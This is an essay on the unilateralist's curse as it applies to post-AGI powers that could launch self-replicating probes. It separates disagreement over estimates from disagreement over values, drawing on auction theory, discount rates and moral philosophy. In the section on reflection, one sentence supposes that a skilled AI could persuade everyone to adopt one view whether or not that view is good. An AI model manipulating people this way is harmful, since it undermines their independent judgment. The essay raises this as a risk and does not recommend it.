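# Disagreement over values and disagreement over estimates among post-AGI powers

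## The unilateralist's curse and two kinds of disagreement

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to go ahead with an initiative too often when any member can do so alone. This can happen even if no member is reckless or selfish, because each member's judgment of whether the initiative would do more good than harm contains some error, and the member who overrates it most is the one who acts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the standard model of the problem and proposes several ways to avoid it.

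In the model of the unilateralist's curse, all the actors want the same thing and differ only in their estimates of what the initiative would bring about. Without that assumption, two actors may disagree about an initiative because they expect different results or because they want different results. More evidence can resolve the first kind of disagreement but may not resolve the second, so it is an open question how far the model and its remedies apply when actors want different things.

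The question matters most for post-AGI powers. These are states, coalitions or AI-governed actors that can each take steps affecting everyone once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can do the work of human researchers, even if computing power stops growing. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a single country or company could gain more power than the rest of the world combined by acquiring resources elsewhere in the solar system.

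### Five powers and a launch

Suppose five such powers can each build and launch self-replicating space probes, which land on an asteroid or planet, make copies of themselves from the material there, and send the copies onward. Nobody can recall the probes after launch. Each power can also choose restraint, which means not taking an available, irreversible step that would affect all the powers.

The example is more plausible than it sounds. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to launch replicators towards every reachable galaxy. They assumed each replicator would weigh 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, with 500 tons as a cautious upper limit. A swarm of solar collectors built from the material of Mercury would supply the energy. For the 30-gram replicator, their most energy-intensive launch design needed about six hours of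 the swarm's output. They also assumed that self-replicating machines and AI will become available at some point in the next few millennia, and that machines can automate any task a person can perform. A post-AGI power would be in a position to make both of these assumptions true.

A launch might secure enormous resources and carry life beyond the reach of any single disaster, but it might also go badly for everyone else. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay on governing space after superintelligence, counts unconstrained expansion among the harms that one rogue star system could impose on all the others, because a race to claim territory could burn up resources just to push more probes closer to the speed of light. According to the essay, it is unclear how large that waste would be.

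Writers on the Fermi question (why, if alien civilisations are common, nobody has seen any) have long relied on the idea that one launch is enough. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts David Brin's principle that alien species will not all behave the same way, so a single civilisation's decision to send probes should have been enough for them to reach every star by now. That civilisation may simply have wanted something the others did not, without having miscalculated anything.

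### The model

Call the true value of the launch V, with zero standing for no launch. No power observes V directly. Each sees V + d, where d is a random error that is independent from one power to the next, and each launches if the sum comes out above zero. With N powers and a V below zero, the chance of at least one launch is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that a single error falls below x.

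Suppose the launch is a bad idea, with V = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A power launches by mistake when its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. Each power therefore has an 84.1% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so at least one launches 58% of the time.

| Powers able to launch | Chance of at least one launch when V = −1 |
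|--|--|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

(The exact figure for four is 49.9%, a hair under the 50% that Bostrom and colleagues report the risk as passing at that point.)

A single power acting on its own estimate is as likely to err too high as too low. The bias comes from selection, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of five such errors averages about +1.16. The highest estimate moves further from the truth as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, on which the average of many independent judgments moves towards the truth as the group grows.

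The problem is one-sided. If V were +1, the five would miss the opportunity only if every one of them underestimated V by more than 1, which would happen about once in ten thousand cases. The opposite problem arises where any one actor can block a step, as with a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it. Too few steps are then taken, because the most pessimistic judgment decides.

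Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should lower their readiness to act alone enough to remove the bias. The powers could share their evidence, and if all five acted on the average of their readings, a launch at V = −1 would happen about 1% of the time. Without talking to anyone, each could instead estimate what the launch is worth assuming that its own choice is decisive because nobody else will launch. They could leave the matter to a designated decider (the paper's deliberately silly example is the tallest), which would bring the risk back to the 16% for a single power. Or they could hold a majority vote and abide by it, which would make the risk about 3%, since three of the five would have to make the same mistake.

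Reasoning from decisiveness is the least obvious of these. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, works through a simpler case in which the step is either good or bad. Each actor starts with a prior (its probability before considering its evidence) of 50% for each possibility, then gets a signal of fixed reliability. Suppose five powers each get a signal that is right 75% of the time. A power with a favourable signal has a posterior (its probability after considering that evidence) of 75% that the launch is good. But its choice matters only if the other four don't launch. If they don't launch because all four had unfavourable signals, the posterior drops to under 4%, so the power should not launch either.

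The other four powers can follow the same argument. If all five hold back whatever their signals, their restraint carries no information, and a power with a favourable signal should trust its signal after all. The powers can avoid this problem by randomising. Under the post's formula, each launches on a favourable signal somewhat less than half the time, which cuts the chance that a bad launch goes ahead from 76% to 43%. A majority vote would cut it to 10%. In the model with normal errors, Bostrom and colleagues get a similar effect by raising the threshold for launching. If the prior for V is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, two powers should launch only on a reading above 0.54, and four only on a reading above 1. At V = −1, the chance that at least one of four powers launches would then be about 9%, instead of 50%.

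### Where the shared values come in

All of this assumes that V is the same for all five powers. Bostrom and colleagues assume this from the start, since they take the value of the initiative to depend on its contribution to "the common good" and not on who undertakes it. Their principle of conformity likewise applies only to someone "acting out of concern for the common good".

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, the earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), is more explicit. In a note on game theory, it assumes that "all agents share a single utility function". A utility function ranks outcomes numerically by how much an actor wants them, so actors who share one agree about the worth of every outcome, including how much of one good thing to give up for another. This assumption allows the paper to treat the actors as identical and conclude that, if a strategy is the best one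 for all of them to follow together, none can do better by departing from it alone. The remedy therefore needs no outside enforcement. This may not hold for actors with different utility functions.

The working paper leaves open what the common good consists of. The common good depends in part on the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, but the distribution of wellbeing may also matter, and some things may have value apart from anyone's wellbeing. The argument requires only that all actors pursue the same good, whatever it is.

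In a further note in the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues observe that self-interested actors can make the wrong decision for the common good in two ways. Their interest may differ from the common good, or they may overestimate what the step would do for their interest. The first is a difference in values and the second an error of estimate, though the paper does not develop the distinction. Bostrom and colleagues return to motives in a note on mafia bosses, any one of whom could wreck their cartel by withdrawing. The bosses might sincerely believe they are serving the common good, and might then follow the principle of conformity and hold the cartel together.

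The published article comes closest to the distinction in a remark on the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues write that some vetoes presumably reflect differences in national interest, while others may reflect different estimates of what a resolution would contribute to the common good. They mention that in 2011 the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a government cast such a veto because of that forecast or on behalf of an ally, and the government has reason to offer the forecast in either case.

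The article's geoengineering example has the same ambiguity. Twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decline, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. It may have misread the climate models, or it may be a hot country that read them correctly and would gain from the cooling.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, doubts that such a story would play out. He argues that parties now negotiate matters of that size at tedious length, having to exchange their estimates along the way, until all the powerful actors at least grudgingly accept the result. This is a fair description of how states handle pollution. But such negotiations both correct forecasts and trade off interests, and they can succeed at one while failing at the other. Armstrong also makes exceptions for risks of rare disaster, under-regulated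 areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three.

### Differences in probability and differences in utility

A formula makes the distinction exact. List the outcomes that a step might have, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the actor gives it, and add up the results:

judgment = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Not taking the step has a utility of zero, so an actor who maximises expected utility takes the step when its expected utility is positive. Expected utility depends only on the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes, so two actors can judge the step differently only if they differ on one or both. They disagree over estimates when they assign different probabilities to the same outcomes, and over values when they assign those outcomes different utilities.

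Suppose that a launch can go only well or badly, and compare three of the powers.

| Power | Probability that the launch goes well | Utility if it goes well | Utility if it goes badly | Judgment |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | 40% | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| B | 70% | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| C | 40% | +2 | −1 | +0.2 |

B and C both launch. B wants the same thing as A but thinks success is more likely. C makes the same estimate as A but cares more about success. If all three learned that the true chance of success was 40%, B would decide not to launch, while C would still launch because 40% was already its estimate.

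*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* draws the same distinction in another way. In its model, an actor goes ahead when the probability it assigns to a good result exceeds a threshold, q, which depends on how bad a mistaken launch is compared with a missed opportunity. In the table, A and B have a threshold of one half and C has one of one third. The post gives all its actors the same q and describes them as "equally altruistic", so it too assumes shared values.

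Moral philosophers drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to the curse. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson separated disagreement in belief, where two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they have desires or plans that cannot all be satisfied. In one of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a mother does not want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Most real disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. When a union and a company argue over wages, they may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford, and they also want different things. To tell the two kinds apart, Stevenson imagined both sides agreeing on every factual matter they had considered.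 If their aims still diverged, the issue would remain unresolved.

Mulligan's *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* uses two examples to show that the two kinds of disagreement call for different procedures. In the first, three doctors all want to save a patient but disagree about which of two treatments will work. Two are junior doctors who pick the right treatment 70% of the time, and the third is a specialist who picks it 85% of the time. The best procedure gives the specialist's vote enough weight to decide the outcome alone, and the junior doctors have no grounds for complaint, since the patient is more likely to live. In the second, a group of friends want to eat at different restaurants. There is no correct answer that one of them is more likely to know, so the procedure should be judged on whether it treats them fairly.

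Mulligan thinks that most political disputes, possibly all of them, resemble the doctors' case. He believes that opponents of a carbon tax are mostly sceptical about climate change, rather than convinced of it but unconcerned. He counts a dispute as a joint search for the truth even if the parties share only a very thin goal, such as justice. He is surely right that disputes over facts are often mistaken for disputes over preferences. But a thin shared goal is less help to the five powers, because two of them could both want a just use of the galaxies and still rank every particular use differently, and those rankings determine who launches.

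### Adding a value offset

The original model needs only one more term to accommodate different aims. Let each power see

V + b + d

and launch if the sum is positive. V is now the common component, the part of the launch's value that is the same for every power. The value offset, b, is the part that comes from a power's own aims and would survive full information. It may be positive for one power and negative for another. The error, d, is the same as before. If every b is zero, this is the model of Bostrom and colleagues. If every d is zero, the powers know exactly what a launch would bring about and differ only in how much they want it.

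With V again at −1, suppose one power has no offset and an error of +1.5, while another has an offset of +1.5 and no error. Both arrive at +0.5 and launch. An observer can't tell from the launch or the +0.5 whether the cause was an error or an offset. Full information would lower the first power's figure to −1 and leave the second's at +0.5.

To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, we can ask whether two powers would still judge the launch differently if both had full information about what it would do. Any difference that would remain is a difference in values, and the rest is a difference in estimates.

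"Full" has to mean more than "pooled". If five powers share a prior and pool their readings, they reach the same posterior, so their estimates no longer differ. But the average of five readings still contains some error, and they may all be wrong together. Powers with different priors can study the same pooled readings and reach different posteriors. This is still a disagreement over estimates, because learning the outcome would end it. So a dispute that persists after a thorough briefing doesn't prove a conflict of values.

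Bostrom and colleagues describe a case from Australian history that involves both an estimate and a value. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, which went on to overrun large areas of farmland. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and might provide "a touch of home", as well as some hunting. His estimate of the harm was badly wrong. His wish for a touch of home was a preference, which evidence about ruined crops might have outweighed but could not have shown to be mistaken.

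The extra term changes what counts as a mistake. If estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, a power with an offset of +1.5 launches 69% of the time at V = −1, compared with 16% for a power with no offset. By its own values, the power with the offset should launch every time. Its mistakes are the 31% of cases in which it doesn't launch, so better information would make it launch more often.

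In the formula, only the total V + b has a fixed meaning for each power, since adding 1 to V and subtracting 1 from every offset would change nobody's behaviour. The test therefore measures the gap between one power's offset and another's. The formula also treats errors as unrelated to aims, which is not quite true, because the same misreading of the facts leads to a larger error when a power has more at stake. In the table of three powers, overrating the chance of success by 30 percentage points would raise A's judgment by 0.6 but would raise C's by 0.9, because C's stakes are larger.

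### Common and private values in auctions

Economists encountered the same distinction decades earlier in auction theory. Bostrom and colleagues present the unilateralist's curse as a moral counterpart of the winner's curse, the tendency of winning bidders to overpay. Whether a winner has reason to worry about overpaying depends on the kind of item being sold.

*A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) describes two models that earlier work had treated separately. In the private-values model, each bidder knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the others. This fits goods that people buy to consume. In the common-value model, the object is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. Drilling rights are the usual example, because the oil under a tract is worth roughly the same to every company, and each company has its own estimate of that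 value. Even if all the estimates are unbiased, the company with the highest one tends to win, and on average it will have overestimated.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, gives the reasoning for two bidders. Each has a noisy estimate of the oil's true value, and the bidder with the higher estimate wins. The winner can infer that the other bidder's estimate was lower. Given this and the winner's own estimate, the oil's expected value is lower than the winner's estimate, so winning can be "bad news". A sensible bidder allows for this in advance and bids less, just as a power that reasons from decisiveness sets a higher threshold for acting.

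That inference does not apply when values are purely private. A collector who outbids everyone for a painting she intends to keep learns that the others wanted it less, but this gives her no reason to want it less. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, her best bid is exactly what the painting is worth to her, whatever the others do. The winner's curse occurs only when the object's value has a component common to all bidders, but it can affect bidders with no common purpose, such as the rival oil companies.

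There is good evidence that the effect occurs where a common component exists. Petroleum engineers blamed it for the low profits that oil companies earned on offshore tracts in the 1960s. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter later compared companies that already held a neighbouring tract, and so knew more about the geology, with companies that did not. In theory, the outsiders should roughly break even on average but lose money on tracts for which no neighbour bids, because a well-informed neighbour's decision not to bid suggests that the oil prospects are poor. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that the data matched these predictions.

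The restraint of four powers is likewise evidence against launching the probes, but only to the extent that it reflects V. If the four hold back because their offsets are negative, the fifth learns only about its rivals, not about the merits of the launch.

Most sales combine private and common values. The common-value theory "offers no role for differences in individual tastes", as Milgrom and Weber put it. The private-values theory doesn't cover a painting that may be a fake or that the buyer may want to resell. Their general model includes both theories as special cases. The model closest to V + b + d is in Goeree and Offerman's *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (1999), which gives each bidder a private cost and a separate, noisy signal of a value common to all. If there is no uncertainty about the common value, the object goes to the bidder who values it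 most. Otherwise, a bidder with an average private cost who overestimates the common value can beat a rival to whom the object is worth more. This happens more often as the uncertainty grows, until the auction does no better than handing out the object at random.

That is a good outcome in an auction, because the losing bidders keep their money, but a launch affects all five powers. Even without errors, the power with the highest V + b will launch whenever that sum is above zero, however much the launch harms the other four.

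## Attitudes to risk, time and moral truth as borderline cases

A disagreement is easy to classify when one power has misread the odds or plainly wants something else. It is harder to classify when two powers accept the same forecast but differ in how much risk they will bear or how much they care about the distant future. One power may also describe its own interest as everybody's. And if there are moral truths, a power's values could be mistaken, in which case what looks like a value offset would be another kind of error.

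### Attitudes to risk

Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of doubling a power's resources, from 100 units to 200, and a 40% chance of cutting them to 20. The average result is 128 units, so a power that values every unit equally would launch. Another power might value every doubling equally. It would gain one doubling if the launch succeeded but lose more than two if it failed, so it would not launch. The first power would launch if the chance of success were above about 44%, and the second only if it were above about 70%.

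Economists call the cautious power risk averse. In expected utility theory, risk aversion is a feature of the utility function, so the two powers differ in their values. Evidence may still end the dispute in practice, because they disagree only when the best estimate lies between their thresholds. If further tests of the probes raised the estimated chance of success to 80%, both powers would launch, and if they lowered it to 30%, neither would.

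The example also shows that "full information" can mean two things. The powers would still disagree if both knew that the true chance was 60%, but they would agree if they knew how the launch would turn out, because both want the doubling and neither wants the loss. Using the second meaning would wrongly class attitudes to risk as mistaken estimates, so "full information" is better defined as the best probabilities that anyone could have before the launch. Engineers can find a flaw in a probe's design, but nobody can find out how its copies will behave in a million years, so investigation can't resolve a difference in attitudes to that remaining risk.

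Some philosophers treat risk aversion as separate from the utility function. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational actor may give the worst outcomes extra weight, beyond how bad they are. Two powers could then agree on every probability and utility and still disagree about the launch. This adds a third source of disagreement to the two in the formula. For the curse, it belongs with values, since no fact about the launch would show that either power had the wrong weights.

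### The dispute over discount rates

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which economists reduce future costs and benefits to get their present value. At 3%, £103 next year is worth £100 today. The Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report on climate change for the British government, called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this advice depended "decisively" on a discount rate close to zero.

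*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Stern's central discount rate as 1.4% and Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%. A loss of £1 million a century from now counts as about £249,000 today at Stern's rate and about £12,000 at Nordhaus's. Stern and Nordhaus could therefore agree on every detail of the climate and still recommend very different policies.

That makes the dispute sound like one over values, but a discount rate has several parts. A standard formula, the Ramsey Rule, gives it as

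discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less just because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If our descendants will be richer than we are, an extra pound will matter less to them, which is a reason to discount even if δ is zero. Stern's rate is roughly 0.1% for δ plus 1.3% for growth, with η equal to 1.

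Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists with publications on discounting and asked for each part separately. They received 185 sets of figures.

| Part of the discount rate | Average answer | Range of answers | What more evidence could settle |
|--|--|--|--|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.1% | 0 to 8% | Only the part that stands for the risk of extinction |
| Effect of wealth on the value of consumption (η) | 1.35 | 0 to 5 | How people behave, but not how much inequality is acceptable |
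| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.7% | −2 to 5% | All of it, in time |
| Real risk-free interest rate | 2.4% | 0 to 6% | All of it, in time |

If the economists' answers on δ, η and g varied independently, differences over growth forecasts (g) would account for about a quarter of the variation in the rates that the Ramsey Rule implies. Most of the rest would come from δ and η. This is only a rough guide, because most of the economists did not follow the rule when they recommended a rate. Their recommendations averaged 2.3%, while the rule applied to their own answers gave 3.5%.

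Nordhaus and Stern also disagreed about what a discount rate is for. Nordhaus bases his on the returns people actually get on investments, and Stern bases his on an ethical view of what people today owe future generations. In the survey, 80% of the economists thought both considerations relevant. Those who relied wholly on forecast returns would recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than those who relied wholly on justice. Better data could show what investments will return over the next century, but not whether those returns are the right standard.

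Nordhaus's best-known argument against Stern appeals to moral intuition rather than data. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*, he imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that will destroy 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that, by the Stern Review's reasoning, it would be worth giving up 15% of the world's consumption today to remove it, which he finds absurd. A reader who agrees has a reason to reject a near-zero rate, but someone who finds the payment expensive but not absurd has made no mistake about the climate.

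Even pure time preference is partly a matter of estimates. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written on discounting. In both professions, those who wanted δ above zero most often cited the risk that there would be no future society to benefit. One economist's forecast, which could be wrong, put this risk at about 0.2% a year, or an 18% chance of catastrophe within a century. There is also considerable uncertainty about the other parts of the discount rate. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought that economists were much less sure of the right one than their models implied.

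Evidence can therefore remove disagreement over growth, investment returns and the risk of extinction, but not over how much later people should count or how much inequality between generations is acceptable. People can still agree on a discount rate without settling those questions. More than three-quarters of the economists found a rate of 2% acceptable, as did all but one of the philosophers who gave a range, though only about half of the 29 philosophers gave any figures. The published version is titled *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

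Powers deciding whether to launch probes would have less room to compromise. At a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, a benefit 10,000 years away counts for about 1/22,000 as much as the same benefit today. A power that discounts even slightly would care almost entirely about a launch's early effects, while one with no time preference (δ = 0) might care almost entirely about the distant galaxies.

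### Self-interest presented as the common good

A power that launches in order to claim territory will probably say that it is protecting life from extinction, and it may believe this. Evidence that a launch would not protect life should change the power's mind if it is sincere, but if it is lying, it will look for another excuse.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, whose conduct did follow his stated reasons. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.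 If the German threat had been a pretext, he would have had no reason to leave when he stopped believing in it.

Many cases lie between Rotblat and the liar, because people tend to believe what suits them. Suppose V is −1 and a power has an offset of +0.5 from the territory it would gain. With accurate forecasts, it would value the launch at −0.5 and hold back. But if wishful thinking adds 0.6 to its estimate of the common benefit, it values the launch at +0.1 and goes ahead. Correcting the forecast would restrain this power without making it any less self-interested, so self-interest alone is no reason to give up on evidence. If the offset were +1.5, the power would launch even with accurate forecasts.

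Stated principles are also an unreliable guide to values. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), recalls that when the American federal government opposed gay marriage, conservatives wanted the decision made nationally and liberals wanted it left to the states. When the government came to support it, each side adopted the other's principle. A power's theory of the common good may be equally adaptable. One test is whether the power accepts the same theory when a rival invokes it.

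The power may also sincerely think its own citizens matter more than others, and give their gains more weight in its idea of the common good. In that case it has made no factual error and told no lie, and information about the launch would not change that weighting.

### Whether values are estimates of a moral truth

So far, some part of each disagreement has been beyond the reach of evidence. A moral realist might deny this. On the realist's view, some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, and a power that weighs its own citizens too heavily is as wrong as one that misjudges a probe's reliability. The argument for extending the remedies for the curse to values then has three premises:

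1. There is a moral truth about how good or bad a launch would be, whatever any power wants.
2. Each power's values respond to evidence about that truth.
3. The powers' moral errors are at least partly independent of one another.

It follows that the powers should treat one another's values as evidence, just as they treat one another's forecasts. In the formula V + b + d, a single moral value, M, and a moral error, e, would replace the common component V and the offset b. Each power would see M + e + d, which is the standard model of the unilateralist's curse with a larger error. If M is −1 and both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of five powers launches is 75%, up from 58% with the estimation error d alone. If the five acted on the average of their judgments, the chance of a launch would fall to about 6%.

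Moral anti-realists reject the first premise. In their view, there are no moral truths independent of what people want or approve. Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, offers a theory on which a claim about what someone ought to do is roughly a claim about what would best promote some end the speaker has in mind. A power that wants expansion can then say "we ought to launch", and a power that wants untouched galaxies can say "we ought not to", without either saying anything false. Their disagreement lies in the conflicting preferences they express.

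Whether to defer to someone depends on their goals as well as their knowledge, as an example of Finlay's helps to show. A kidnapper forces Angie to fire one of two six-chambered revolvers at her own head. The left one holds one round and the right one holds three, so she reasonably decides on the left. A fellow captive, Bertie, knows that five people have already fired the left revolver and survived, and that no one has spun the cylinder since the first shot, so its next shot will kill. Angie should take his advice because he knows more and wants her to live. Even if the kidnapper knew everything that Bertie knows, her opinion of what Angie ought to do would be worthless to Angie if it served a different end.

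The realist can reply that even without a moral truth, a power can be wrong about its own values. It may want something out of confusion or ignorance and would stop wanting it after more thought. Its present values are then an estimate of the values it would hold on reflection. This seems right, but each power is then estimating its own reflective values, and another power's values are evidence about those only if the two would reach similar values on reflection. A power could also hedge by giving some weight to the possibility that realism is true, but if there is no moral truth, it will have given up things it cares about for nothing.

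The second premise conflicts with Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very capable AI system could devote itself to making paperclips, and becoming more capable would only make it better at this. The thesis is compatible with moral realism, because such a system might know the moral truth and not care about it, and whether it launches depends on what it cares about.

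Defenders of the premise can reply that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Humans will govern some post-AGI powers, and AI systems trained on human writing, including moral argument, will govern others. The values of these powers will therefore not be a random draw from all possible goals.

Sharon Street has argued, however, that natural selection favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true. Training an AI likewise favours whatever behaviour earns a high score. The usual reply is that selection also gave us the ability to count, and people went on to discover a lot of mathematics that didn't help them survive. Moral reasoning might have outgrown its origins in the same way. But there is no agreed way to check a moral conclusion as mathematicians check a proof. A power might also fix its values deliberately,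 for instance by building an AI government to uphold one doctrine permanently. Its values would then no longer respond to evidence, even if they had before.

**The third premise** fails to the extent that the powers have made the same mistakes. Human societies share an evolutionary history, and AI systems learn from much the same text. For long periods most societies accepted slavery, and a vote among them would have endorsed it. If all five powers in the example above shared a single moral error, while their factual errors remained independent, acting on the average would leave an 18% chance of a bad launch instead of 6%, and adding more powers could never bring it below 16%. Agreement among powers with a common origin is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the realist is right that partial independence is enough for the remedies to do some good.

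Even if all three premises hold, the remedies would be harder to apply to values than to forecasts. An oil company that overestimates a tract finds out when it drills, but no comparable event reveals a moral error. The powers therefore could not learn how large their errors tend to be or whose values are most reliable, and each could go on thinking that its own were. (Under Aumann's agreement theorem, whether powers that know one another's opinions can rationally continue to disagree depends on their priors.) The second premise looks the weakest for AI-governed powers because it requires their values to be open to moral argument, which their developers may be unable to ensure or may not want.

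### Convergence under reflection

The realist's argument and the reply to the anti-realist are both more useful if powers that start with different values would agree after enough thought. Today's difference in offsets would then be temporary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the best-known proposal to rely on this, suggests that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act on these idealised wishes where they agreed and leave matters open where they conflicted. The proposal assumes only that enough of humanity's wishes would fit together once people had thought them through, not that there is a moral truth.

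Others hope that people could do the reflecting themselves. William MacAskill and Toby Ord have each discussed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself reasonably safe, then put off irreversible steps such as settling other star systems until it had a better idea of what was worth doing. This might take centuries, but the galaxies will remain available for far longer.

There is some evidence that values are more flexible than they seem. Alexander writes that hardly anyone applies their stated principles consistently. People who say that foreigners should count the same as fellow citizens rarely want to spend the American health budget for the poor on African clinics, and people who say that a country should look after its own still give money after foreign disasters. Most people have both instincts to some degree. But Alexander also had a girlfriend who shared nearly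 all his views except that she thought it good to create additional happy people, and he did not. They debated this about a dozen times and came no closer to agreeing.

The survey of philosophers also had mixed results. Of the philosophers, 64% chose a pure time preference of zero, compared with 25% of the economists. Long study of ethics may lead people towards impartiality between generations, or impartial people may be more likely to become philosophers. But some of the philosophers gave high figures, and the sample was tiny.

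Reflection may also produce agreement for bad reasons. The same power could reach different conclusions depending on the order in which it met the arguments. A skilled enough AI could persuade everyone to adopt one view, whether or not that view was any good. Even if humans agreed, we could infer little about an AI-governed power whose goals had a different origin. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who doubt that values will converge widely, put more hope in compromise. A long reflection would also end as soon as anyone launched, so it would need protection from the unilateralist's curse before it could help solve that problem.

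### Refining values before acting

Reflection may be worthwhile even if it does not bring values closer together. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove this for actors who have not fully worked out what they want. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they see only two options, sharing the orange or fighting over it, and any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. After some thought they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so dividing the orange that way is better for both.

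London and Mohseni call this step refinement. An actor splits an option it had treated as a single thing into more specific versions, which it may value differently. Suppose a power values a launch at +1 before considering what the probes should do on reaching an inhabited system. It then distinguishes a launch that would leave such systems alone from one that would not, and finds it values one version at +1.6 and the other at +0.4. The average is still +1, but the power can now choose the version it values more.

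The general theorem assumes that an actor's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects, on average, to have after refining the option. It also assumes that the actor is uncertain about the result, with a negligible chance that the versions of the option will turn out exactly equal. Under these assumptions, refinement has positive expected value as long as it uses no time or other resources, because the best of several unequal versions is always better than their average.

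If refinement has drawbacks, the actor should continue as long as the benefits of the next round are expected to outweigh its drawbacks. This assumes that each round brings less benefit than the one before. If the drawbacks of even the first round would outweigh its benefits, the actor should not reflect at all.

London and Mohseni then consider zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player splits an option into two versions, and the payoffs of each version differ slightly from the original, at random and independently for the two players, so they no longer have to sum to zero. According to the theorem, both players can expect to gain if they settle on the equilibrium that is best for their joint welfare. The player who splits the option gains because it can pick the version that suits it, but it is less obvious why the other player should benefit from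 that choice. Even if the other player only broke even on average, though, the game would have become positive-sum.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. London and Mohseni acknowledge that the result fails if the players believe every refinement will preserve the conflict, as in chess or poker. They think this is seldom true of markets and diplomacy. Two powers quarrelling over resources might discover that they want different resources, but if each wants to be the only one with influence over the galaxies, dividing their options more finely would not remove the conflict.

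A related theorem covers two parties bargaining over a single resource. Refinement reveals that the resource has two parts, which the parties may value in different proportions. Suppose one power gets 80% of its value from nearby energy and 20% from distant territory, and another has the opposite priorities. An even split of both parts gives each power half of what it wants. If each takes the part it prefers, both get 80%. With priorities of 60% and 40%, they would get only 60% each. The gains grow as the parties' priorities diverge, and are greatest when neither wants anything that the other wants. The theorem shows that parties can benefit from understanding their values better while continuing to differ, at least where the thing in dispute can be divided. A launch that affects everyone may not be divisible in this way. The theorem is not evidence that values converge under reflection.

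### What reflection means for restraint

How a power sees restraint depends heavily on whether it regards its values as provisional. Suppose a power values launching probes at +1 now, but thinks that after fifty years of reflection it will value the launch at either +3 or −1, with equal odds. If it launches now, it gets +1 on average. If it waits, it can launch only in the good case, which is worth +1.5 on average before allowing for the delay. Waiting is valuable because the power cannot recall the probes. If it could, it might as well launch now and reflect while they travel.

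The delay makes the +1.5 worth less today, by an amount that depends on the power's discount rate. At 0.1% a year it is worth about +1.43, so the power should wait, but at 2% it is worth only +0.56, so the power should launch. The break-even rate is about 0.8%.

Another power might also value the launch at +1 but regard its values as final, so that it expects to want the same thing in fifty years. It might still wait for better forecasts. But if it is also satisfied with the forecasts it has, waiting can only reduce what the launch is worth, and a rival may get there first.

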